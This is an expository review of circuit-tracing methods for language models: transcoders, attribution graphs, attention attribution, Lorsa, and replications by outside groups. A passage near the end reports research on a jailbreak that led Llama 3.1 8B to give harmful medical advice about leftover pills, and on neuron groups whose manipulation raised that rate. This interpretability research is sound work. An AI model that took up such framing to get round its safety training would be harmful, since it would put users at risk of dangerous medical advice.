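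Momentum, one of the averages Adam keeps, may be unnecessary. The survey reports some success without it, and dropping it would save about 82 GB in this example. McDougall and colleagues set momentum to zero for all of Gemma Scope 2, so this has worked at a fairly large scale. Storing the averages in eight bits also worked in some cases.

Sparse kernels are GPU routines that save computation by skipping inactive features. In the survey's benchmark, 128 of 524,288 features were active per token, so a dense multiplication would do 4,096 times as much arithmetic in the decoder. The actual speedup is smaller because fetching the right decoder vectors from memory becomes the bottleneck. For about a million tokens, PyTorch's sparse multiplication took 8.35 seconds with the COO storage format and 0.87 seconds with CSR. A specialised routine from Meta was slightly faster than CSR, but the researchers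 recommend CSR for most purposes because it is more flexible.

These routines are faster than dense multiplication only when few enough features are active. Draye and colleagues found that the threshold was about 100 active features when each layer had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and about 20 when it had 8 times as many. JumpReLU training usually starts with many more active features than it ends with, so CLT-Forge starts with dense multiplication and switches to the sparse routines automatically.

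Dead features are a less visible waste of memory. A feature that is never active gets little or no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it tends to stay dead. One remedy, AuxK, is an extra loss that trains dead features to predict the active features' reconstruction error. Another, the preactivation loss, pushes inactive features towards their threshold. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the preactivation loss can keep useless features alive. They recommend tracking a moving average of how often each feature fires, instead of the last time it fired. A decline in this average is visible before the feature dies. Plotting each layer of a CLT separately also helps, because a good overall average can hide a failing layer.

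### Whether shuffling matters

Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and often activate the same features, so a training batch drawn from only a few documents is unrepresentative of the text as a whole. Shuffling the tokens solves this, but a full shuffle requires storing the activations first.

Anthropic shuffled its data token by token for the March 2025 CLTs and found that performance was significantly worse without shuffling. Five months later, the joint survey reported that training without shuffling had minimal impact on the final result but was less stable. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen are first authors of both publications.

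Neither publication gives figures, so it is hard to say how large the disagreement is. Batch size could explain the difference. The survey suggests that shuffling matters less when batches are large enough, presumably because a large batch contains many documents anyway. Transcoder size could also contribute. Anthropic's largest CLT had 30 million features, many of which must be very rare, and a rare feature may appear many times in one document and then not again for a long time.

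A partial shuffle is easy to do. The survey recommends keeping a buffer of at least a million tokens, drawing from it at random during training, and refilling it as it empties. For Llama 3.2 1B, a million tokens take up about 131 GB, which fits in the main memory of a large server. Anthropic also suspected that a partial shuffle would work as well as a full one. Skipping the shuffle would be reasonable only when memory is short and batches are large.

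### Libraries and ready-made transcoders

EleutherAI's Sparsify is the simplest starting point for PLTs. Its package page, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, shows how to start training with a single command.

EleutherAI adapted this library into clt-training, which trains CLTs. It computes activations as needed instead of storing them, so it doesn't need a large disk, but it can't shuffle them. The code is designed for groups with few GPUs. Each GPU holds part of the features' encoders, and the GPUs exchange only the indices and values of the active features, which are a tiny fraction of the total. This requires TopK or another activation function that gives exact zeros. On four A40 GPUs, this method reached 47.8% of the theoretical computing speed, compared with 40% for the usual division by features. EleutherAI's Attribute library, an alternative to circuit-tracer, can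 compute graphs from the CLTs.

The main advantage of CLT-Forge, from March 2026, is that it covers the whole process in one place. It can store activations or compute them as needed, supports both JumpReLU and TopK, uses a language model to label features, and passes the finished CLT to circuit-tracer. It also has its own interface for viewing graphs and changing features. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, in line with earlier CLTs. They say that, to their knowledge, it is the first open-source library to train a CLT on a model with a billion parameters. That is doubtful, since the joint survey had already reported CLTs for the same Llama model and described clt-training as suited to models with one to two billion parameters.

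A third library, *decode clt*, recommends training with BatchTopK and then converting the result to JumpReLU. With BatchTopK, whether a feature is active on a token depends partly on the other tokens in the batch. Converting to JumpReLU removes this dependence by using a fixed threshold.

It is worth checking for existing transcoders before training new ones. Hansen has published CLTs for Qwen3 that work with circuit-tracer, which can also load Meta's Top-K PLTs. Lin and colleagues give no quality measurements for these PLTs, so a user should first check the replacement score on a few prompts.

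Gemma Scope 2 is the most complete collection. It has PLTs for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, in base and instruction-tuned versions, with and without skip connections. Google DeepMind says that covering models up to 27 billion parameters is important for studying behaviour that appears only at scale. The technical paper lists CLTs only for the two smallest models, so the mention of a CLT folder on Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page seems to be part of a general description of the collection.

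The choice of L0 in this collection limits the length of prompt a user can trace in full. The "small" PLTs have 10 to 20 active features per layer, and Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so each token activates 260 to 520 features. circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500 feature nodes then covers 14 to 28 tokens. With the "big" PLTs, which have 90 to 150 active features per layer, it covers two or three tokens. circuit-tracer can still trace longer prompts, but it leaves out some features. For most purposes, graphs from the small PLTs already contain many features that pruning can remove.

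### Tracing neurons instead

Researchers train transcoders because they believe a model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether this training is necessary. The team, from Stanford University and the research lab Transluce, traced circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B without training anything to replace them.

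Arora and colleagues argue that earlier work was wrong to compare SAE features with the individual entries of an MLP layer's output vector. Those entries have no special meaning, because the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' values before that matrix. The nonlinear function acts on each of these values separately, which favors representing different things in different neurons. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

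They also needed a way to trace effects through the neurons' nonlinear functions. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the neurons. They used RelP, which they and Jafari and colleagues developed at the same time. RelP runs the model on a prompt and then freezes the nonlinear parts at the values they had during that run. Attention weights and normalisation scales stay fixed, as in an attribution graph.

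A Llama neuron has one more complication. It reads two numbers from the stream, g and u, and its value is

g × σ(g) × u

where σ(g) is a factor between 0 and 1. If g is 2 and u is 3, then σ(g) is 0.88 and the neuron's value is 5.28. RelP freezes the 0.88. But multiplying each input by its gradient would still give 5.28 for g and 5.28 for u, which is twice the real total. RelP therefore halves the gradient, so each input gets 2.64 and the sum is correct.

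One backward pass then gives every neuron a score equal to its activation times the gradient of the output. The method keeps the highest-scoring neurons.

The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. On 40 new pairs, they kept only the selected neurons and set all the others to their average values. They measured

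(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. They call this faithfulness, although it tests only whether the circuit preserves the output. About 200 neurons were enough to bring it close to 1, out of roughly 459,000 in the model. Disabling those same neurons removed nearly all of the preference. SAE features needed circuits of about the same size.

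They then repeated the Dallas example on the instruction-tuned model. The trace returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

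Neurons are parts of the model, so tracing circuits through them involves no reconstruction error and no substitute that might compute differently. The method also works at any point in a model's training, while transcoders would need retraining as the model changes. Anthropic had expected graphs of raw neurons to yield interesting insights.

Supporters of transcoders can object that the experiments compare neurons with SAEs rather than with PLTs or CLTs, and nobody recommends SAEs for this purpose any more. Arora and colleagues reply that the burden of proof is on the other side, because Anthropic never tested its tracing method with neurons in place of the CLT, except in a version that selected neurons by activation. Both points are fair, but the most important comparison, between neurons and transcoders, is still undone. Replacement scores couldn't settle it, because a graph of all the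 neurons has a perfect score by construction.

A small circuit can still be hard to read. When the researchers tested connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. In the Dallas circuit, they set aside more than 200 of the 257 neurons, after excluding 12 others by hand. Some of the remaining neurons fit their groups only loosely. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Superposition would lead us to expect such mismatches, which make a neuron's label a less reliable guide to what the neuron does on a new prompt.

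An edge between two transcoder features at the same position is a fixed weight times an activation, while an edge between two neurons contains frozen factors, such as the 0.88 above, that change with the prompt. The neuron method therefore doesn't separate what the model has learned from what the prompt contributes, and that separation was the original reason for using transcoders.

The problem of too many neurons may be easier to solve. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups neurons by which input tokens activate them and which outputs they promote. A language model then describes each group. A second model uses the description to predict the group's behaviour, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real behaviour. On the state capitals task, descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77, against 0.78 for human labels, and descriptions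 of a group's effect on the output scored 0.81, against 0.65 for human labels. The automatic descriptions had an advantage because the program generated several and kept the one with the best score. The researchers still chose the number of groups by hand.

The same program could group transcoder features instead of neurons. But if a model has no transcoders, it makes sense to try a neuron trace before reserving eight GPUs to train them, because the trace needs no training and finds the important nodes in one backward pass.

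## Adding attention to the graph

Graphs of transcoder features and graphs of neurons both hold the attention weights at their values from the real run, so they show what a head copied from one token to another but not why it attended to the token it copied from.

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge directly from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" output. Haiku evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why it copied from "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad", which is the main question for prompts like this one.

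The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. When a user asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph has an edge from the letter B in the list to the output, but it doesn't show why the attention heads read from that letter instead of A or C.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Anthropic, July 2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues write that this gap makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts. To address it, they break each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features. The OpenMOSS group at Fudan University replaced the attention layers instead.

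### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions. The query position is where the head writes its output, and the key position is one it may read from. In a standard head, the score is

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Here x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions. A softmax then turns all the scores for one query position into attention weights that add up to one.

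The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each stream if the other stays fixed. Suppose an SAE describes each stream as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

score(q, k) = sum over i and j of a_i(q) × a_j(k) × (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms with constants and errors

The first two factors are the activations of feature i at the query position and feature j at the key position, and d_i and d_j are the features' decoder vectors. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution.

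The third factor comes only from trained weights, so each term resembles an edge between two transcoder features, but with a second activation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) derives the same coefficient and notes that researchers can compute it in advance for every pair. (Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make W_QK depend on the distance between the tokens. The coefficient is then fixed only for a given distance.)

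A variant of the Aunt Sally prompt gives a two-by-two example. Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found the features below, but the numbers are invented. The activations are in brackets, and the third number in each product is the fixed coefficient.

| Query feature on the last "Mary" | Key feature on "Sue": "token after Mary" (3) | Key feature on "Sue": "name of aunt or uncle" (2) |
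|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The four terms add up to a score of 4.5. Most of it comes from two matches: "Mary" with "token after Mary", and one aunt's name with another. The mixed pairs contribute almost nothing, as Kamath and colleagues also found in Haiku.

The head must compare more than one property to produce this table. If it compared only one, each entry would be a number for its row times a number for its column, and multiplying the two entries on each diagonal would give the same result. Here the results are 4.8 and −0.06, so the table has rank 2.

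The terms with constants can matter too. If the query's constant pairs strongly with a key feature, the head favours tokens with that feature whatever the query is. In this example, Haiku's heads generally tended to attend to names regardless of the query.

QK attribution explains a token's score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens. If the only alternative to "Sue" had a score of 1.5, "Sue" would get 95% of the attention. If the alternative had a score of 4.5, "Sue" would get 50%, even though the table would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to find which terms kept a head from attending elsewhere.

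The lists can also be long. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out this quadratic growth, and adds that the features that determine where a head attends may differ from those that matter for what it copies. In the Aunt Sally example, the heads attend to a token because it is an aunt's name, and copy the particular name "Sally".

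### Finding the heads behind an edge

To use these scores in a graph, a researcher first needs to know which heads carried each edge. This is difficult in transcoder graphs because an edge can combine millions of routes through chains of heads in different layers.

Kamath and colleagues avoid such chains by placing nodes at every layer, so an edge can pass through only one attention layer. To do this, they considered replacing the attention layers with sparse networks, training SAEs on the attention outputs, or training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. They chose the last option because with the other two, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

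The contribution of head h to an edge from feature s to feature t in the next layer, which they call a head loading, is

a_s × a_t × (d_tᵀ W_O W_V d_s) × A_ts

where W_O, W_V and the attention weight A_ts all belong to head h. When the features are at different positions, the head loadings add up to the whole edge, since only attention moves information between tokens. At the same position, the edge also has a part that passes through the MLP layer and a part that stays in the residual stream.

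A considerable drawback of this choice is that effects through an MLP layer are no longer linear when there are SAE features on both sides of it. Dunefsky and colleagues had used transcoders to solve this problem. Anthropic's extended graphs therefore explain attention better but MLP layers less cleanly.

Even within one layer, many heads can contribute to the same edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces their number by training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, then uses circuit-tracer and CLTs to compare the result with the original. On average, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the attribution behind an edge. In one case, five heads did what had taken more than forty in the original. The graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which may not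 use the same mechanisms as the original.

### What the method found in Haiku

The copying in the Aunt Sally prompt is an example of induction, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came after it. Kamath and colleagues traced two steps in this process.

At the first "Sally", one group of attention heads copies the information that the previous token was "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from query features for first names paired with key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", another group of heads reads from "Sally". These heads seem to combine searches for any name and for the name of an aunt or uncle.

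To test the second step, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the chosen heads' attention score calculations. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features influence where the heads attend, because the intervention did not directly change anything else, including the information available for copying.

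However, it required changing roughly 3–10% of the heads. The researchers suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head takes over. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. The analysis also leaves out position, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts and the model had to choose the more recent one.

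In the multiple-choice question, the important key-side features represent "correct answer". The heads attend more to tokens with these features in any context, especially when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to option A or C. They report that the effects on Haiku's answer confirmed the mechanism.

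This explains how Haiku finds the option it has marked as correct, but only partly explains how it determines that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace this step further.

In the most surprising case, a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow, two groups of heads check directly whether the colour matches the fruit. A yellow feature on the query side and a banana feature on the key side raise the scores of "concordance heads" and lower those of "discordance heads". Replacing yellow with red reverses these effects. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it does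 so.

The clear difference between the two answers was in which heads carried the features on "banana". The features themselves did not differ in any informative way, so a graph with frozen attention could not have shown the difference. When the researchers suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one in the inputs to these heads' attention scores, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to play similar roles in checking whether 18 + 5 = 23.

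Kamath and colleagues also confirmed an earlier guess about how Haiku produces opposites. When Haiku completes the French for 'The opposite of "small" is' with "grand", particular attention heads turn features for "small" into features for "large". Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made the model favour synonyms of "small", such as "faible".

These are first case studies on short prompts in one model, and the names for the heads describe only what they do on those prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic released in May 2026 for studying what a head does across many texts.

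### Replacing the attention layer

QK attribution keeps the model's own heads, but a head may be as hard to interpret as a neuron. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that models store attention operations in superposition, with one operation spread over several heads and one head taking part in several operations. They cite an earlier attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2, which failed for more than 90% of them. If a head takes part in several operations, its scores mix features from all of them, so a list of feature pairs can be misleading.

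Their replacement is Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, a layer with thousands of small heads. Each head reads a single number from every token and writes in a single direction. For position i, head h computes

z_i = A_i1 (w_v · x_1) + A_i2 (w_v · x_2) + … + A_ii (w_v · x_i)

and adds z_i w_o to the output. The vector w_v works like a transcoder's encoder and w_o like its decoder, while the attention weights determine which tokens count. At each position, the layer keeps only the K heads with the largest values of z. Training minimises the squared difference between the layer's output and that of the original attention layer.

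The sum also shows where an activation came from. If a head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.7 and reads the number 4 there, "Sally" contributes 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to z.

Ideally, each small head would also have its own simple rule for where to attend. But performance fell sharply when He and colleagues reduced the dimension of the QK half, possibly because a head needs to compare several properties at once, as in the Mary Sue example. They kept the original dimension and saved parameters by letting groups of heads share QK weights. These are the sizes for the two models they studied:

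| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Covering all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 billion Lorsa parameters, twice as many as the model itself has. For each model, He et al. trained Lorsa on text sampled from 800 million tokens.

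Some Lorsa heads are finer versions of attention heads that other researchers had already described. One Lorsa head for Pythia-160M does induction only for the word "you". It attends to a "you" that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, which is often "with", "thank" or "do". Two of the model's original heads contribute almost equally to this behavior, so examining either one alone would have given an incomplete account.

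In Llama 3.1 8B, three heads copy the first number of "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Anthropic found a similar split between rough size and last digit in Haiku, but in how the model adds two numbers rather than how it retrieves one.

In automated tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. They scored higher in 6 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

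The shared QK weights are the most serious limitation, because they make it uncertain whether each head can be understood independently. In early attempts, He and colleagues also failed to find heads that work together across layers, such as a previous-token head that supplies information to an induction head. Kamath and colleagues did trace that connection in the Aunt Sally prompt. Lorsa also replaces one layer at a time, so it can miss an operation that several layers share.

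Another problem was that most of the Lorsa heads never became active. In August 2025, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* offered a partial explanation. Attention outputs lie mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace, and standard random starting weights are not adapted to it. Starting the Lorsa heads inside that subspace, with QK weights taken from the original heads, sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction.

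### Complete graphs on Neuronpedia

In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers. OpenMOSS calls the result a Complete Replacement Model in the news list for *Llamascopium*, its open training library. Graphs made from such models became available on Neuronpedia in April, but only for Qwen3-1.7B.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs that show transcoder features as circles and Lorsa heads as triangles. Clicking on a triangle lists the features that contribute most to its attention score, both individually and in query-key pairs. The graphs therefore combine both solutions, using Lorsa heads as nodes and feature pairs to explain where those heads attend. Unlike Anthropic's version, they also keep transcoders for the MLP layers.

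The graphs can become very large. Neuronpedia's *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64* lists about 16,000 Lorsa heads in a layer, with 64 active at a time. Across Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers, that adds about 1,800 attention nodes per token before pruning. Errors are also a concern, since Kamath and colleagues had rejected sparse replacements for attention because error nodes dominated their graphs.

### Which group drew on which

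The two groups influenced each other and did some of their work in parallel. He and colleagues took the idea of attention superposition from a January 2024 note in which Anthropic constructed a case with five attention operations stored in two heads. They also cite Anthropic's March 2025 paper on circuit tracing.

Ge and colleagues at Fudan worked on QK attribution before Anthropic did. In May 2024, as part of their study of transcoder circuits, they examined which features produce an important attention score. Kamath and colleagues say their closest predecessor is a study that computed QK attributions for the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John" and analysed them in transcoder graphs. That description fits the work of Ge and colleagues. Anthropic added head loadings, which find the relevant heads systematically, and covered a wider range of cases. Wynrow and Sharkey also worked on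 QK features in 2024. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) lists their method, which learns a sparse mask to find matching features.

OpenMOSS and Anthropic seem to have developed sparse replacements for attention in parallel. OpenMOSS dates Lorsa to 29 April 2025, and Anthropic described its "multitoken transcoders" on the Transformer Circuits Thread the same month. Both carry features from earlier tokens to later ones, but multitoken transcoders combine the original heads' attention patterns, while Lorsa learns new ones. The complete graphs of 2026 build on Anthropic's method, and Neuronpedia presents them as an extension of it.

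In August 2025, the joint survey by Lindsey and colleagues reported that nobody had reproduced Anthropic's attention method on an open model. Kamath and colleagues had invited others to add the method to the open library and interface. However, the circuit-tracer changes that Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026 concerned only transcoders. Attention patterns were still frozen in the graphs made with the library for *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, published that month. In September, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still listed attention routing among the things these graphs don't explain. For now, anyone who wants attention in the graph can use Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia or train Lorsa layers for another model with OpenMOSS's library.

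## What outside groups built and found with the tools

Most outside work still uses the simpler graphs, in which attention patterns stay fixed. Only part of this work runs on circuit-tracer, because several groups implemented Anthropic's method in their own code.

### Two replications in small language models

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to give a war an end date later than its start. It describes a CLT with about 590,000 features and a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Goodfire chose this task to compare its graph with the 2023 analysis by Hanna, Liu and Variengien. It wrote its own training and graph code and displayed the graph in Anthropic's viewer.

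The team selected the features with the largest effects on the ten most likely next tokens. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the logit of every possible ending.

The 2023 analysis had found neurons that compare the two years and so promote different endings for different starting years. Many of Goodfire's features were cruder. One of the most influential promoted endings above about 60 for almost any starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from about 1706 to 1714, and a third only for 1711. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, which are usually wrong for this task. Dunefsky and colleagues had also found a feature that worked against the correct answer.

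One unexpected feature responds to parity. When the starting year is odd, the feature promotes even endings and suppresses odd ones, although there is no reason for wars that begin in odd years to end in even ones. It ranked sixth of 146 features by effect on the ending "20". In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as on the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that the feature represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one case.

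Goodfire reports no interventions, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 uses parity here at all. A simple test would be to suppress the feature in the original model and see whether probability moves from even years to odd ones. Another reason for doubt is that, for many features, the calculated effects on the logits did not match the texts that activated the feature most, and Goodfire could not explain why.

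The study shows that an independent team can build a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) from Anthropic's description and get relevant features from a single prompt. It is much weaker evidence that those features match GPT-2's own mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably come from how sparse transcoders are trained.

A second replication concerns grammar. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue in two ways. In "Because the suspect changed the file, he was arrested", the file is what the suspect changed. In "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded", the file is the subject of a new clause. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller found features in Llama 3.2 1B for tokens that end a clause and for tokens that are the subject of a sentence. Changing these features changed how the model continued the fragment.

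This is better evidence than Goodfire's in one respect, because an intervention confirmed that the features matter. But Lindsey and colleagues, who describe the result, give no success rate. They say that transcoder circuits revealed the features, but they don't name the software. Hanna is also one of circuit-tracer's two lead authors, so this was not really an outside test of the method.

### Models that read or draw images

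*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extended circuit-tracer to Gemma 3 4B, which converts each picture into 256 tokens and processes them together with the text. Gemma's image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so the researchers, mostly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, changed the graph code to allow this. They also trained a PLT for each of the model's 34 layers on a mixture of text and images, which took about 60 hours on eight H100s.

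Images make graphs very large. Each transcoder keeps up to 48 features active per token, so one picture can activate

256 × 34 × 48 = 417,792 features

The researchers kept circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, which is less than 2% of that number. Drawing the graph took 20 minutes on one H100. To label a graph with about 1,000 features, they needed another 20 GPU-hours to find the images and texts that activate those features.

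In their clearest test, they gave the model a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated features for Earth, which they had found by tracing the same prompt with a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. In another graph, features for hands strongly activate "five" and outweigh the features that count, which may explain why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand.

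*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* gives no success rates for such tests, and people chose and grouped the features by hand. The researchers ran their interventions with the transcoders in place of the MLP layers, so the results are better evidence about that modified model than about Gemma itself. I would treat the work as showing that the tools can handle images, and its explanations of Gemma's behaviour as hypotheses.

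The evidence is stronger for image generators. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies circuit tracing, using its own code, to FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture in a few steps. Its transcoders take the current step as an extra input because the same layer receives very different activations at different steps.

An image has no next token to explain, so each graph starts from an internal feature, such as one that activates on red regions. Computing a graph takes about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU.

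The first result is that FLUX relies on the prompt mainly at the start of generation. The model processes the prompt and the picture in two separate streams that exchange information through attention. In graphs for 20 features, the prompt's stream supplied 90% of the attribution at the first of four steps and 5% at the last. Suppressing the prompt's "cat" features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. Other methods had already shown the same pattern in image generators, so this is a useful check that the graphs describe something real.

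The second result comes from comparing graphs with ways of choosing features that take less work. FLUX often draws a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The graph showed that the "red" feature received input from features for objects that are usually red. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the "red" feature together with three others, and tested several ways of choosing those three. For each method they generated 240 pictures, 30 for each of eight prompts, and a person labelled them without knowing which method had produced them.

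| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| "Red" and the three that best separate the prompt from a neutral one | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| "Red" and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

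The graph's lead on colour over features that are often active together with "red" is not statistically significant, but using the graph damaged fewer objects, about 33 of the 240 against 52 for those features. Thirty of the 33 came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry, which suggests that the method fails when colour is a large part of what makes the object recognisable.

These results carried over only partly to a second family of models. On FLUX.1 dev, a close relative, the graph's features fixed the colour in 82% of the pictures that needed it and destroyed 7% of the objects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from Stability AI, the figures were 66% and 33%. The shift from prompt to picture also went only about halfway on that model. The graph's features still did better there than features chosen by joint activity, but they destroyed too many objects to be of much use. Only a vision-language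 model judged these later tests.

Even so, Mazur and colleagues give some of the best evidence from outside Anthropic that a graph helps with a practical task, because they compared using the graph with simpler methods that changed the same number of features.

### Grouping and describing features automatically

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. Its method automatically groups the features in graphs of Gemma 2 2B from Neuronpedia, which were made with the 2.5-million-feature CLT.

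A language model first writes four or five short prompts that resemble the original and vary its concepts. The program records where each feature is most active on these prompts and assigns it a role by fixed rules. For example, it labels one feature in the Dallas graph "say capital" because on the other prompts the feature is active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital". On the original prompt alone, the feature is most active on "is", so it looks like a feature for that word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

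On the Dallas prompt, the program sorted 458 features into eight supernodes, while the hand-made diagram groups about 20 into five. The automatic diagram has a higher replacement score, 0.53 against 0.30, but mostly because it keeps far more features.

Birardi and Paulo therefore also tested the groups by intervention. They asked Gemma for the capital of a state, suppressed the features for that state, and amplified the features for Texas and Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states with automatic groups for the Texas features, and for 38 with the hand-made groups. Randomly chosen features never changed the answer to Austin, and features chosen only for their influence in the graph did so for at most 6 states.

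The automatic and hand-made groups differed by only two states, too few to rank them, but both clearly identified features that matter. The search was generous because the program tried seven combinations of supernodes for each pair, adjusted the strength after a failure, and needed only one success for the pair to count. The search was similar for the random and influence-based features, so the comparison with them is still fair.

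The success rate depends heavily on the subject:

| Task | Pairs tested | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% |
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% |

The rules worked even better for books than for capitals, which is encouraging because Birardi and Paulo developed them on the capitals task. The last two tasks have no hand-made groups, so the low scores there could come from the grouping, the graphs or the CLT.

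ADAG, the program that groups and describes neurons, is based on the idea of attribution graphs but runs on its own code. Besides the state capitals task, Arora and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B to study a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. In the prompt, a hurried user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills. Llama gave harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers.

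ADAG divided the neurons behind these answers into 20 groups. One group, labelled "pills safety redirect", contained 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills". Suppressing it raised the share of harmful answers to 88%. Doubling the activity of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised the share to 90%. The program found these groups without anyone having first mapped the problem by hand.

The labels were less reliable than these two examples suggest. Suppressing a group labelled "medication safety deflection" reduced the share of harmful answers from 28% to zero, although the label implies that the group prevents such answers. Another group, "unsafe pill advice framing", sounds as if it encourages harmful answers, but suppressing it raised their share to 56%. An automatic label is therefore a reasonable first guess that should be tested before anyone acts on it.

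### Graphs as detectors of mistakes

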